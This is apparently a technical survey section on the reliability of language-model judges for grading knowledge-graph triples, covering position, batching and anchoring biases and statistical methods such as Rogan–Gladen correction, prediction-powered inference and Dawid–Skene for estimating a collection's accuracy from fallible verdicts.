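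On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last grade in the list 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often, 28% of the time against 17% for the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. No single order would therefore suit every judge. For five of the six judges, the effect of position was smallest with three or five grades and larger with two or nine, which is a reason to include an "uncertain" grade.

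Telling the judges to ignore the order made no difference, but adding a worked reference point at each end of the scale reduced the effect by about a third.

The order of questions also matters when a prompt asks for several scores at once. Xu and colleagues found that changing a criterion's position in the prompt could shift the average score Qwen3.5-9B gave for it by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A prompt that asks whether a triple is faithful, clear and relevant could have the same problem.

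In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the grades from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5. This changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with letters changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's scores correlated slightly better with human scores when the list was reversed (0.58 against 0.57 on one dataset), so the usual order isn't necessarily the best.

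Li, Dou and colleagues recommend against shuffling the grades because a jumbled scale is less logical, while Xu and colleagues find random orders about as good as carefully balanced ones. They probably disagree because they used the shuffled lists differently. Li, Dou and colleagues graded each answer once per prompt version, so shuffling only replaced one order's bias with another's. Xu and colleagues averaged ten gradings in different orders, which lets the biases cancel out.

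### Batches of triples

Grading 20 triples in one prompt uses fewer tokens than grading each in its own prompt, because the instructions appear only once. It also puts each triple in the judge's context alongside 19 others.

The most direct evidence on triples comes from research on strokes. *Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Construction Methods on the Stroke Domain*, by Atanasovska, Koloski and Kocev, compared four extractors by having GPT-4o mini grade their triples from medical abstracts. The model scored each triple from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including clinical relevance, strength of evidence and potential for harm, and a weighted sum gave an overall quality score. A follow-up by Atanasovska and Koloski, *Constructing and Evaluating a Stroke Knowledge Graph*, tested whether such scores depend on the judge's settings.

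One experiment used 100 triples and kept the prompt wording fixed. It varied the model (GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5), the number of triples per prompt (1, 5 or 20) and, for models that allow it, the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This gave 24 configurations, so each triple had up to 24 scores on each criterion.

The highest and lowest of these scores were 2.47 points apart on average, on a scale that is only four points wide. All the configurations agreed on just 2% of the 1,000 combinations of triple and criterion. The average score rose with the size of the batch:

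| Triples per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 |
| 5 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 2.94 |

Nearly all of the increase came between batches of one triple and batches of five. The most common score was 1 when the judge saw one triple at a time and 3 when it saw 20 at a time.

These differences could change the knowledge graph. If we keep only triples with a quality score above 50 (on a scale from 20.1 to 100.5), 30% remain when GPT-5 is the judge and 68% when GPT-4 is.

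The 2.47-point range probably understates how stable the judges are, because a single unusual score among 24 can widen it. On average, two configurations gave the same score 44% of the time. Some of the disagreement is random, but we can't tell how much with only one score per configuration. The rise in the average is more reliable, since each figure in the table is based on up to 8,000 scores.

Batch size caused more variation than the choice of model in 52.3% of the combinations, so Atanasovska and Koloski describe the batch effect as dominant. But that is barely more than half, and average scores ranged from 2.34 for GPT-5 to 3.09 for GPT-4, a gap more than twice as large as the increase from batching.

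The study has no expert scores for these triples, so it doesn't show which configuration was right. The criteria also cover much more than correctness. For example, (ischemic stroke, subclass of, stroke) is true but irrelevant to treatment. Verdicts of correct, uncertain or incorrect, checked against a passage, would probably vary less.

Unclear wording may also have contributed. The original paper's harm criterion is whether a triple avoids harmful implications, so a harmless triple should get a 5, but the formula for the quality score treats a 5 as bad. If the follow-up kept this wording, some judges may have read the scale backwards. The configurations varied most on potential for harm.

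### How neighbouring items change a verdict

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studied batches in more detail, though not with triples. Its task most similar to a support check was grading students' short answers as correct, partial or incorrect against a reference answer. Xie and Alanwar gave 2,000 answers to five small open-weight judges, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25.

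Putting the same answers into different random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about whether an answer was correct. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels, changed 4% to 8%. In one example, a judge rated an answer correct with 97% confidence when the answer was presented alone, but rated it partial with near certainty in one batch. Larger judges, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent, but new batches still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on this task and on a second one, identifying harmful comments.

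An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss this effect, because some verdicts improve while others get worse, and the overall result hardly changes. For the small judges, AUROC, which measures how well scores separate good items from bad ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), never fell by more than 0.033.

Borderline items are the most affected. If a judge accepts a triple in a share $p$ of all possible batches, the chance that two random batches give different verdicts is

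$$2p(1-p)$$

If the judge accepts a triple in 80% of batches, its verdicts on that triple in two randomly chosen batches will differ 32% of the time. When Xie and Alanwar had the judges rate restaurant and shop reviews, where the right answer is usually obvious, new batches changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

When a judge reaches the twelfth item, it has already read the whole batch and written eleven verdicts, and both can affect its decision. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. Reordering the other items changed 4% of decisions in the first position, compared with 10% to 12% in other positions.

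The direction of the effect depends on the judge. Batching reduced the share of student answers that Qwen3-4B accepted from 43% to 34%, but raised it from 46% to 48% for Gemma 4. The higher scores in the stroke study may therefore not carry over to other judges. The effect could also be stronger or weaker in extraction, because triples batched from the same passage often overlap or contradict each other.

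### Evidence, labels, length and wording

The position of the evidence in a long passage may affect the verdict. A judge that accounts for the condition "in patients whose tumours produce PD-L1" in a short paragraph might miss it in the middle of a twenty-page paper. We can test this by moving the deciding sentence to the beginning, middle and end of the same document and counting how many verdicts change.

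Labels in the prompt can also influence the judge. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies judges that decide whether entries in two knowledge graphs refer to the same thing. The judges were sensitive to a label shown with the pair, and stronger judges were more sensitive. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a similar effect by adding a random earlier score to the prompt, and concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence. It is therefore safer to hide the extractor's confidence and any previous verdicts from the judge.

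Judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. In the clinical audit, GPT-OSS-120B rated the summaries of medical reports 1.31 points higher for succinctness than the clinicians did, which fits this pattern. For triples, length matters most when a judge compares whole lists, because a long list may look thorough even if half of its triples repeat the others.

More detailed instructions don't always help. When Pakull and colleagues added the written rules used to train the human raters, all the judges' scores moved further from the clinicians'. Example judgments brought most judges closer to the clinicians on the same task but made one judge much worse at finding errors. These results are a reason to test any new wording on labelled triples before using it.

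### What each remedy cures and leaves

| Remedy | What it cures | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Judging two outputs in both orders | The advantage of coming first or second | Pairs on which the judge keeps changing its choice |
| Shuffling grades or outputs and averaging | The advantage of one place in the list | Misreadings that occur in every order |
| One fact per prompt | The influence of neighbouring facts | Effects of grade order and wording |
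| Fixed settings | Differences caused by a new model, prompt or batch size | Any bias in the chosen settings |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | Random variation | Any bias that is the same in every run |

After a swap test, we can count the reversed choices as ties or give each extractor half a win. Both methods remove the advantage of position from the total, but neither shows which output was better. If many choices reverse, the judge can't reliably separate the two extractors, and a person should look at those cases.

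Shuffling the order of the grades gives most of its benefit within a few runs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with people. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong preference for certain positions, so it is worth measuring that preference first.

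Shuffling works less well for batches. Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine different orders and took a majority vote, but 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained, partly because each item still had the same neighbours. Even when each item was graded in 15 completely different batches, the majority verdict differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases.

Grading one fact at a time completely removes the influence of neighbouring facts, and it may cost less than voting. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which batching saved more than 80% of the token costs. At a saving of 80%, nine batched runs cost 1.8 times as much as grading every item alone. Many systems can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which recovers much of the saving from batching. For triples, it makes sense to put the instructions and the passage first and the triple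 last, so that all the triples from one passage can share the stored part.

Judging facts one at a time gives more consistent verdicts than judging them in batches, but not always more accurate ones. On the harmful comments, for example, the larger judges separated good from bad slightly better in batches. If cost makes batching necessary, Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items alone and reporting how often the batched verdicts match verdicts on single items.

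A low temperature reduces random variation. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. But a low temperature doesn't remove position effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two Qwen3 judges comparing pairs of answers were almost equally unstable at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Xu and colleagues likewise found that temperature had no effect on the preference for certain positions in the list of grades.

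Fixing the settings makes results comparable, provided the model stays the same. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so Shihab and colleagues record the exact version the provider returns, along with the date, the settings, a digital fingerprint of the prompt and every raw answer. Atanasovska and Koloski train two small models to imitate GPT-4o mini's scores. These models always give the same triple the same score, and their overall quality scores correlate with GPT-4o mini's at about 0.82. They also copy GPT-4o mini's biases and repeat them on every run.

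Repeated runs are most useful for finding doubtful facts. Pakull and colleagues ran each judge three times with different random seeds, and the error-flagging verdicts disagreed in 6.5% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the judge. A triple whose verdict changes between runs is a good candidate for human review. Even when all three verdicts agree, the triple could still be wrong, because the judge may have made the same mistake each time.

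## Estimating the accuracy of a whole collection from fallible verdicts

The simplest estimate of a collection's accuracy is the share of triples the judge accepted. This share includes wrong triples that the judge missed and leaves out right ones that it rejected, so if the judge accepted 47%, the true accuracy could be much higher or lower. A small sample of human labels can correct the estimate, although sometimes the labels alone would give an equally good one.

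### From accuracy to the accepted share

A judge can accept a triple because the triple is right and the judge recognises it, or because the triple is wrong and the judge misses the error. The first happens at a rate equal to the judge's sensitivity, and the second at a rate of one minus its specificity:

$$\text{accepted share} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

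Marchesin and colleagues tested how far this share can be from the true value. They asked four models whether the triples in three collections were correct. One was the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, and the others were smaller models from 2024 (Command R, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo). The prompt had six worked examples but no source passage or search results, so the models judged from memory.

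On 9,344 triples from DBpedia, human labels put the accuracy at 85%. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the right triples and rejected 82% of the wrong ones, so its accepted share was

$$0.85 \times 0.52 + 0.15 \times 0.18 = 0.47$$

Taking this figure as the accuracy would imply that more than half of the triples were wrong, when only about one in seven was. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the true accuracy, at 72%. GPT-4o, a larger 2024 model which the researchers tried as a check, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.

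Rearranging the formula shows what went wrong:

$$\text{accepted share} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + \text{accuracy} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

At its error rates on DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 would accept 18% of the triples in a collection if all of them were wrong and 52% if all of them were right. The accepted share equals the true accuracy only when the true accuracy is 27%. It is too high for less accurate collections and too low for more accurate ones.

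An estimate close to the true accuracy doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable. On 1,860 sports facts from NELL, a knowledge graph that a program built from web pages, the true accuracy was 91%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the closest of the four estimates, 88%, but it accepted about 95 of the 167 wrong facts and rejected about 150 correct ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Mistral Nemo caught the most wrong facts, 78%, but gave the worst accuracy estimate, 68%.

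### Running the formula backwards

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{accepted share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medicine, where it estimates the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive. For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, it gives (0.47 + 0.82 − 1) / (0.52 + 0.82 − 1) = 0.29 / 0.34 = 0.85, which is correct.

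It had to be correct, because the error rates came from the same human labels as the 85%. Someone without labels for DBpedia might borrow the error rates from another collection. Here is what would happen with DeepSeek-V3:

| Error rates from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated accuracy of DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.52 | 0.82 | 85% |
| FactBench | 0.69 | 0.94 | 65% |
| NELL | 0.82 | 0.65 | 25% |

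Correcting with the NELL rates gives an estimate of 25%, which is worse than the uncorrected 47%. Applying the DBpedia rates to NELL gives an accuracy of 176%. That is obviously wrong, but the 25% could be mistaken for a real finding.

The model was the same each time, but the facts were different. DBpedia covers many more topics than the sports facts in NELL, and DeepSeek-V3 had probably memorized fewer of its facts. FactBench's artificial errors may be easier to spot. The judge's error rates therefore have to be estimated on the collection being evaluated. They can also vary within a collection, for example between types of relation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can allow for this variation.

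Borrowed error rates are just as risky when we compare two extractors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, especially at catching wrong ones, so no single set of error rates suited both models.

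### Why the correction needs so many labels

Even error rates from the right collection are estimates, and the formula magnifies their errors because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong triples equally often. DeepSeek-V3's J on DBpedia was 0.34. If we had measured its sensitivity as 0.57 instead of 0.52, the estimated accuracy would be 74%, while a measurement of 0.47 would make it almost 100%.

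Measuring the judge's sensitivity to within five points takes about 380 correct triples. But people could estimate the collection's accuracy to within five points by labelling about 200 random triples, without using the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction does better than the same number of human labels used alone, assuming the judge can grade as many items as needed. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity helps only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. At 95%, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. A good extractor may well be more than 83% accurate, and many judges would therefore not be worth using this way.

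The researchers also checked seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, though some, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini met it, so whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce the number of labels by choosing how many right and wrong items to include. They start with about ten of each, then add more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. This is harder with extracted triples because nobody knows which are wrong before labelling them.

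### Correcting the judge's average with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a random sample, then applies the same correction to the rest:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on the rest} + (\text{human average} - \text{judge's average on the sample})$$

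Suppose that an extractor produces 10,000 triples and people label a random 200 of them. The judge grades all 10,000. On the sample, the results are:

| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 160 | 4 | 164 |
| Judge rejects | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

People consider 88% of the sample right and the judge accepts 82%, so the judge's figure is six points too low. If the judge accepts 80% of the other 9,800 triples, adding those six points gives an estimate of 86%.

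We can also start from the human labels, which give an estimated accuracy of 88%. The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the sample than of the rest of the collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of correct triples. The method therefore lowers the estimate to 86%.

How much to lower it depends on how good the judge is. A refined version, often written PPI++, multiplies the judge's part of the calculation by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The factor is close to 1 for an excellent judge and 0 for a useless one, in which case only the human labels count. Here it is about 0.52, so the estimate falls by one point instead of two. These are the results for the example:

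| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accepted share | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 88% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 85% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 86% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 87% | ±3.5 points |

The first row has by far the smallest margin, but that margin accounts only for chance in which triples the judge graded, not for the judge's mistakes. Grading a million triples would shrink the margin further without bringing the estimate any closer to the truth.

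Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, given enough data, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used human labels for 10% of the comparisons and computed 90% confidence intervals. Over 1,000 random splits, the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average and contained the true value about 90% of the time. Rogan and Gladen's correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be informative. In some cases, the intervals around the judges' raw figures never contained the true value.

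The judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed in this test, though. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' verdicts were often only slightly better than chance, so they added little information.

Rogan and Gladen's correction has the advantage that its labels can come from a different collection, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample from the collection whose accuracy we want to know. When Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a collection that was 50% accurate and took the labels from others that were between 25% and 75% accurate, only Rogan and Gladen's correction remained unbiased. It could therefore suit a project that receives a new batch of triples every week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The NELL and DBpedia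 results are a reason to check those rates with new labels from time to time.

Comparisons between extractors are also safer with a separate labelled sample for each. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate samples correctly ranked Gemma 3 as more accurate but estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting whether a figure is raw or corrected, where the labels came from and how many there were, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and which sources of error the confidence interval covers. If J is low, the report should make a weaker claim, since another formula may not help.

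### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated the most that any unbiased correction of this kind can gain from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, with each verdict written as 1 or 0:

$$\text{each human label is worth at most } \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2} \text{ labels}$$

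In the example with 10,000 triples, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so 200 labels combined with the judge give as precise an estimate as about 330 labels alone. For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, $\rho^2$ is only 0.06, and 200 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 213 alone. Adding the judge would reduce the margin of error from 4.9 points to 4.8. With Rogan and Gladen's correction, the same 200 labels would give a margin of about 20 points.

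The paper's main result is that this value can't exceed two if the judge is right at least half the time but makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging. For example, suppose an extractor gets 10 of 100 triples wrong, and a judge rejects all 10 but also rejects 10 correct ones. The judge has then made 10 mistakes too. Half of its rejections are false alarms, and each human label is worth only 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the extractor, the limit rises to four.

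Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. The value stayed below two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the value, but not above two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

This limit may matter less for extraction, because checking a triple against a short passage can be easier than finding it. On the climate triples, Gemini 2.5 Flash made less than half as many mistakes as the extractor. Its kappa of 0.798 implies a correlation of at least that size, so one human label combined with the model's verdicts would be as informative as nearly three human labels alone. People would still have to label a sample.

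A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of triples they need to label. If 95% of triples are right and a judge accepts a random 95%, it will agree with people about 90% of the time, but its verdicts will be uncorrelated with theirs. The share it accepts matches the true accuracy on average, but we would have to label as many triples to know that as we would to estimate the accuracy without the judge.

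### Using verdicts to decide which triples people label

Marchesin and colleagues use the models' votes in a different way. The votes determine how to sample the triples, but only human labels enter the estimate. The method works like this:

1. Each of the four models votes on every triple. A triple's score is the share of models that accept it.
2. A program averages the scores of all triples with the same subject.
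3. It sorts the subjects into at most ten groups with similar average scores.
4. It draws subjects at random from the groups, choosing larger groups more often, and people label up to three triples about each subject.
5. It calculates the accuracy of each group from the human labels, then averages the groups in proportion to the number of triples they contain.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the margin of error is at most five points.

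Fixing each group's share of the sample saves labels when the groups differ in accuracy. Suppose most of the models accept 8,000 triples, of which 98% are right, and most reject another 2,000, of which 60% are right. The whole collection is then 90.4% accurate. A plain random sample might by chance contain too many triples from the worse group, which would make the estimate too low. Fixing the shares removes this source of error and reduces the number of labels needed by about 27%.

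If the votes are poor, the groups will be nearly alike and the method will save little, but bad votes can't bias the estimate. In this example, the models reject many correct triples in the second group, which does no harm because people decide how many triples in that group are correct.

The researchers compared this method with one that also labels several triples per subject but doesn't use groups. These are the average numbers of labelled triples over 1,000 repetitions:

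| Collection | Without groups | Groups from the models' votes | Groups from the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The last column shows what perfect groups would achieve. On NELL, the models' votes came close to this and cut the estimated labelling time from 1.45 hours to 0.67. On DBpedia, they saved only 13% of the labels, because the votes did little to identify which subjects had accurate triples. The savings also varied widely between repetitions; the number of labels for NELL had a standard deviation of 40.

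The estimates were slightly too high on the two collections that were mostly right. They averaged 92% for NELL, where the true figure was 91%, and 87% for DBpedia, where it was 85%. One likely reason is the stopping rule in step 6. A sample that happens to contain few wrong triples has a smaller margin of error, so the process tends to stop early on samples that overstate accuracy. Deciding the sample size in advance, or at least setting a minimum, would reduce this problem.

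Having four models vote on every triple cost at most $7 for these collections, but it would be expensive for tens of millions of triples. For three versions of a graph with 20 million triples, the researchers had the models vote on 50,000 and trained small models to imitate those votes on the rest. This reduced the number of human labels needed by 8% to 15%. The errors in these graphs were artificial, so the savings could be different on graphs with real errors.

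### What agreement among judges can show without human labels

When there are no human labels at all, several judges can still be compared with each other. Suppose that three judges make their mistakes independently and that each is equally good at recognising right and wrong triples. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of triples that two of them grade correctly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $A_{12}$ satisfies

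$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find all three values. If every pair agrees on 82% of the triples, the left side is 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so each judge must be right 90% of the time. If each judge also accepts 82% of the triples, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives an accuracy of 90% for the collection, without any hand-labelled triples.

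The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates the share of right triples and each judge's error rates together, by finding the values that best explain the pattern of votes. It does not assume that judges are equally good at recognising right and wrong triples. The votes would fit equally well if the right and wrong triples were swapped and the judges were usually mistaken, so the method has to assume that the majority is usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the model to language-model judges.

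The method also has to assume that the judges' errors are independent once we know whether a triple is right. With three judges, we can't check this from the votes. The frequencies of the eight possible vote patterns give seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns to estimate (the accuracy of the collection and two error rates per judge). Estimating them uses all seven numbers and leaves none to test the assumption. A fourth judge would allow some checking, but it wouldn't reveal an error that all four share.

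An invented collection shows how much harm shared errors can do. Of its triples, 80% are right, 10% are clearly wrong, and 10% are wrong in a subtle way that fools all three judges. On everything except the subtle errors, each judge is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Each pair then agrees on about 91.5% of the triples. This is what the calculation above would find:

| | Estimate from agreement | Truth |
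|---|---|---|
| Triples each judge grades correctly | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy of the collection | 90% | 80% |

The calculation counts the subtle errors as right, because all the judges accepted them.

Judges are unlikely to be independent in practice, because language models tend to share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a method that models the dependence between judges to avoid counting the same evidence several times. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that this dependence may not follow the patterns that older statistical methods allow for.

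*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. The researchers had the judges label 1,000 items with known answers. They also simulated judges who had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for differences in item difficulty, and compared the accuracy of the real and simulated majority votes. This is a good test of a panel, but it requires known answers, which a new collection lacks.

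Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because interpreting it doesn't require their errors to be independent. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a triple that is either right or wrong, one of them must be mistaken. On DBpedia, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 72% of the triples and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 47%, so they disagreed on at least 25% and their error rates must add up to at least 25 points. This minimum was enough to prove that at least one judge was unreliable, but it was far below the actual total of about 73 points, measured against human labels.

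### Sending disputed triples to experts

Disagreement can also show where to use an expert's time. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues tried this on the Computer Science Knowledge Graph in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (2025). The graph contains 41 million statements from 6.7 million publications. One of its triples, (text classification, includes, text processing), arguably has the subject and object the wrong way round.

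SCICERO, the program that builds the graph, already checks its triples automatically. The researchers designed nine ways to extend this check and tested them on about 3,600 triples. Three used people, three used language models, and three used both. The paper was submitted in September 2024, so the language models are from that year or earlier.

| Check | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCICERO's existing check | 75% | About 77% |
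| Language models, with no people | 87% | About 72% |
| Experts for triples on which the automated methods disagreed | 80% | 82% |

Recall, which also enters into F1, is here the share of correct triples that the check keeps. The figures imply that SCICERO's own check kept about 80% of them, while the language models, which produced the most precise graph, kept only a little over 60%. When experts decided the disputed cases, the check kept about 84% and was still more precise than SCICERO alone. The paper describes the human effort as minimal.

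In this combined approach, experts check only the triples that the automated methods disagree on, so they never see an error that all the methods accept. Their labels alone also can't be used to estimate the graph's accuracy, because disputed triples are probably wrong more often than others. To estimate it, experts can also label a random sample of the undisputed triples, and we can weight each group's accuracy by its share of the collection. Suppose a collection of 10,000 triples has 2,000 disputed ones. Experts check all 2,000 and find 60% right, then check a random 100 of the other 8,000 and find 95 right. The accuracy of the collection as extracted is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%, with a margin of error of about three and a half points. The extra 100 labels may also reveal errors that every automated method missed.
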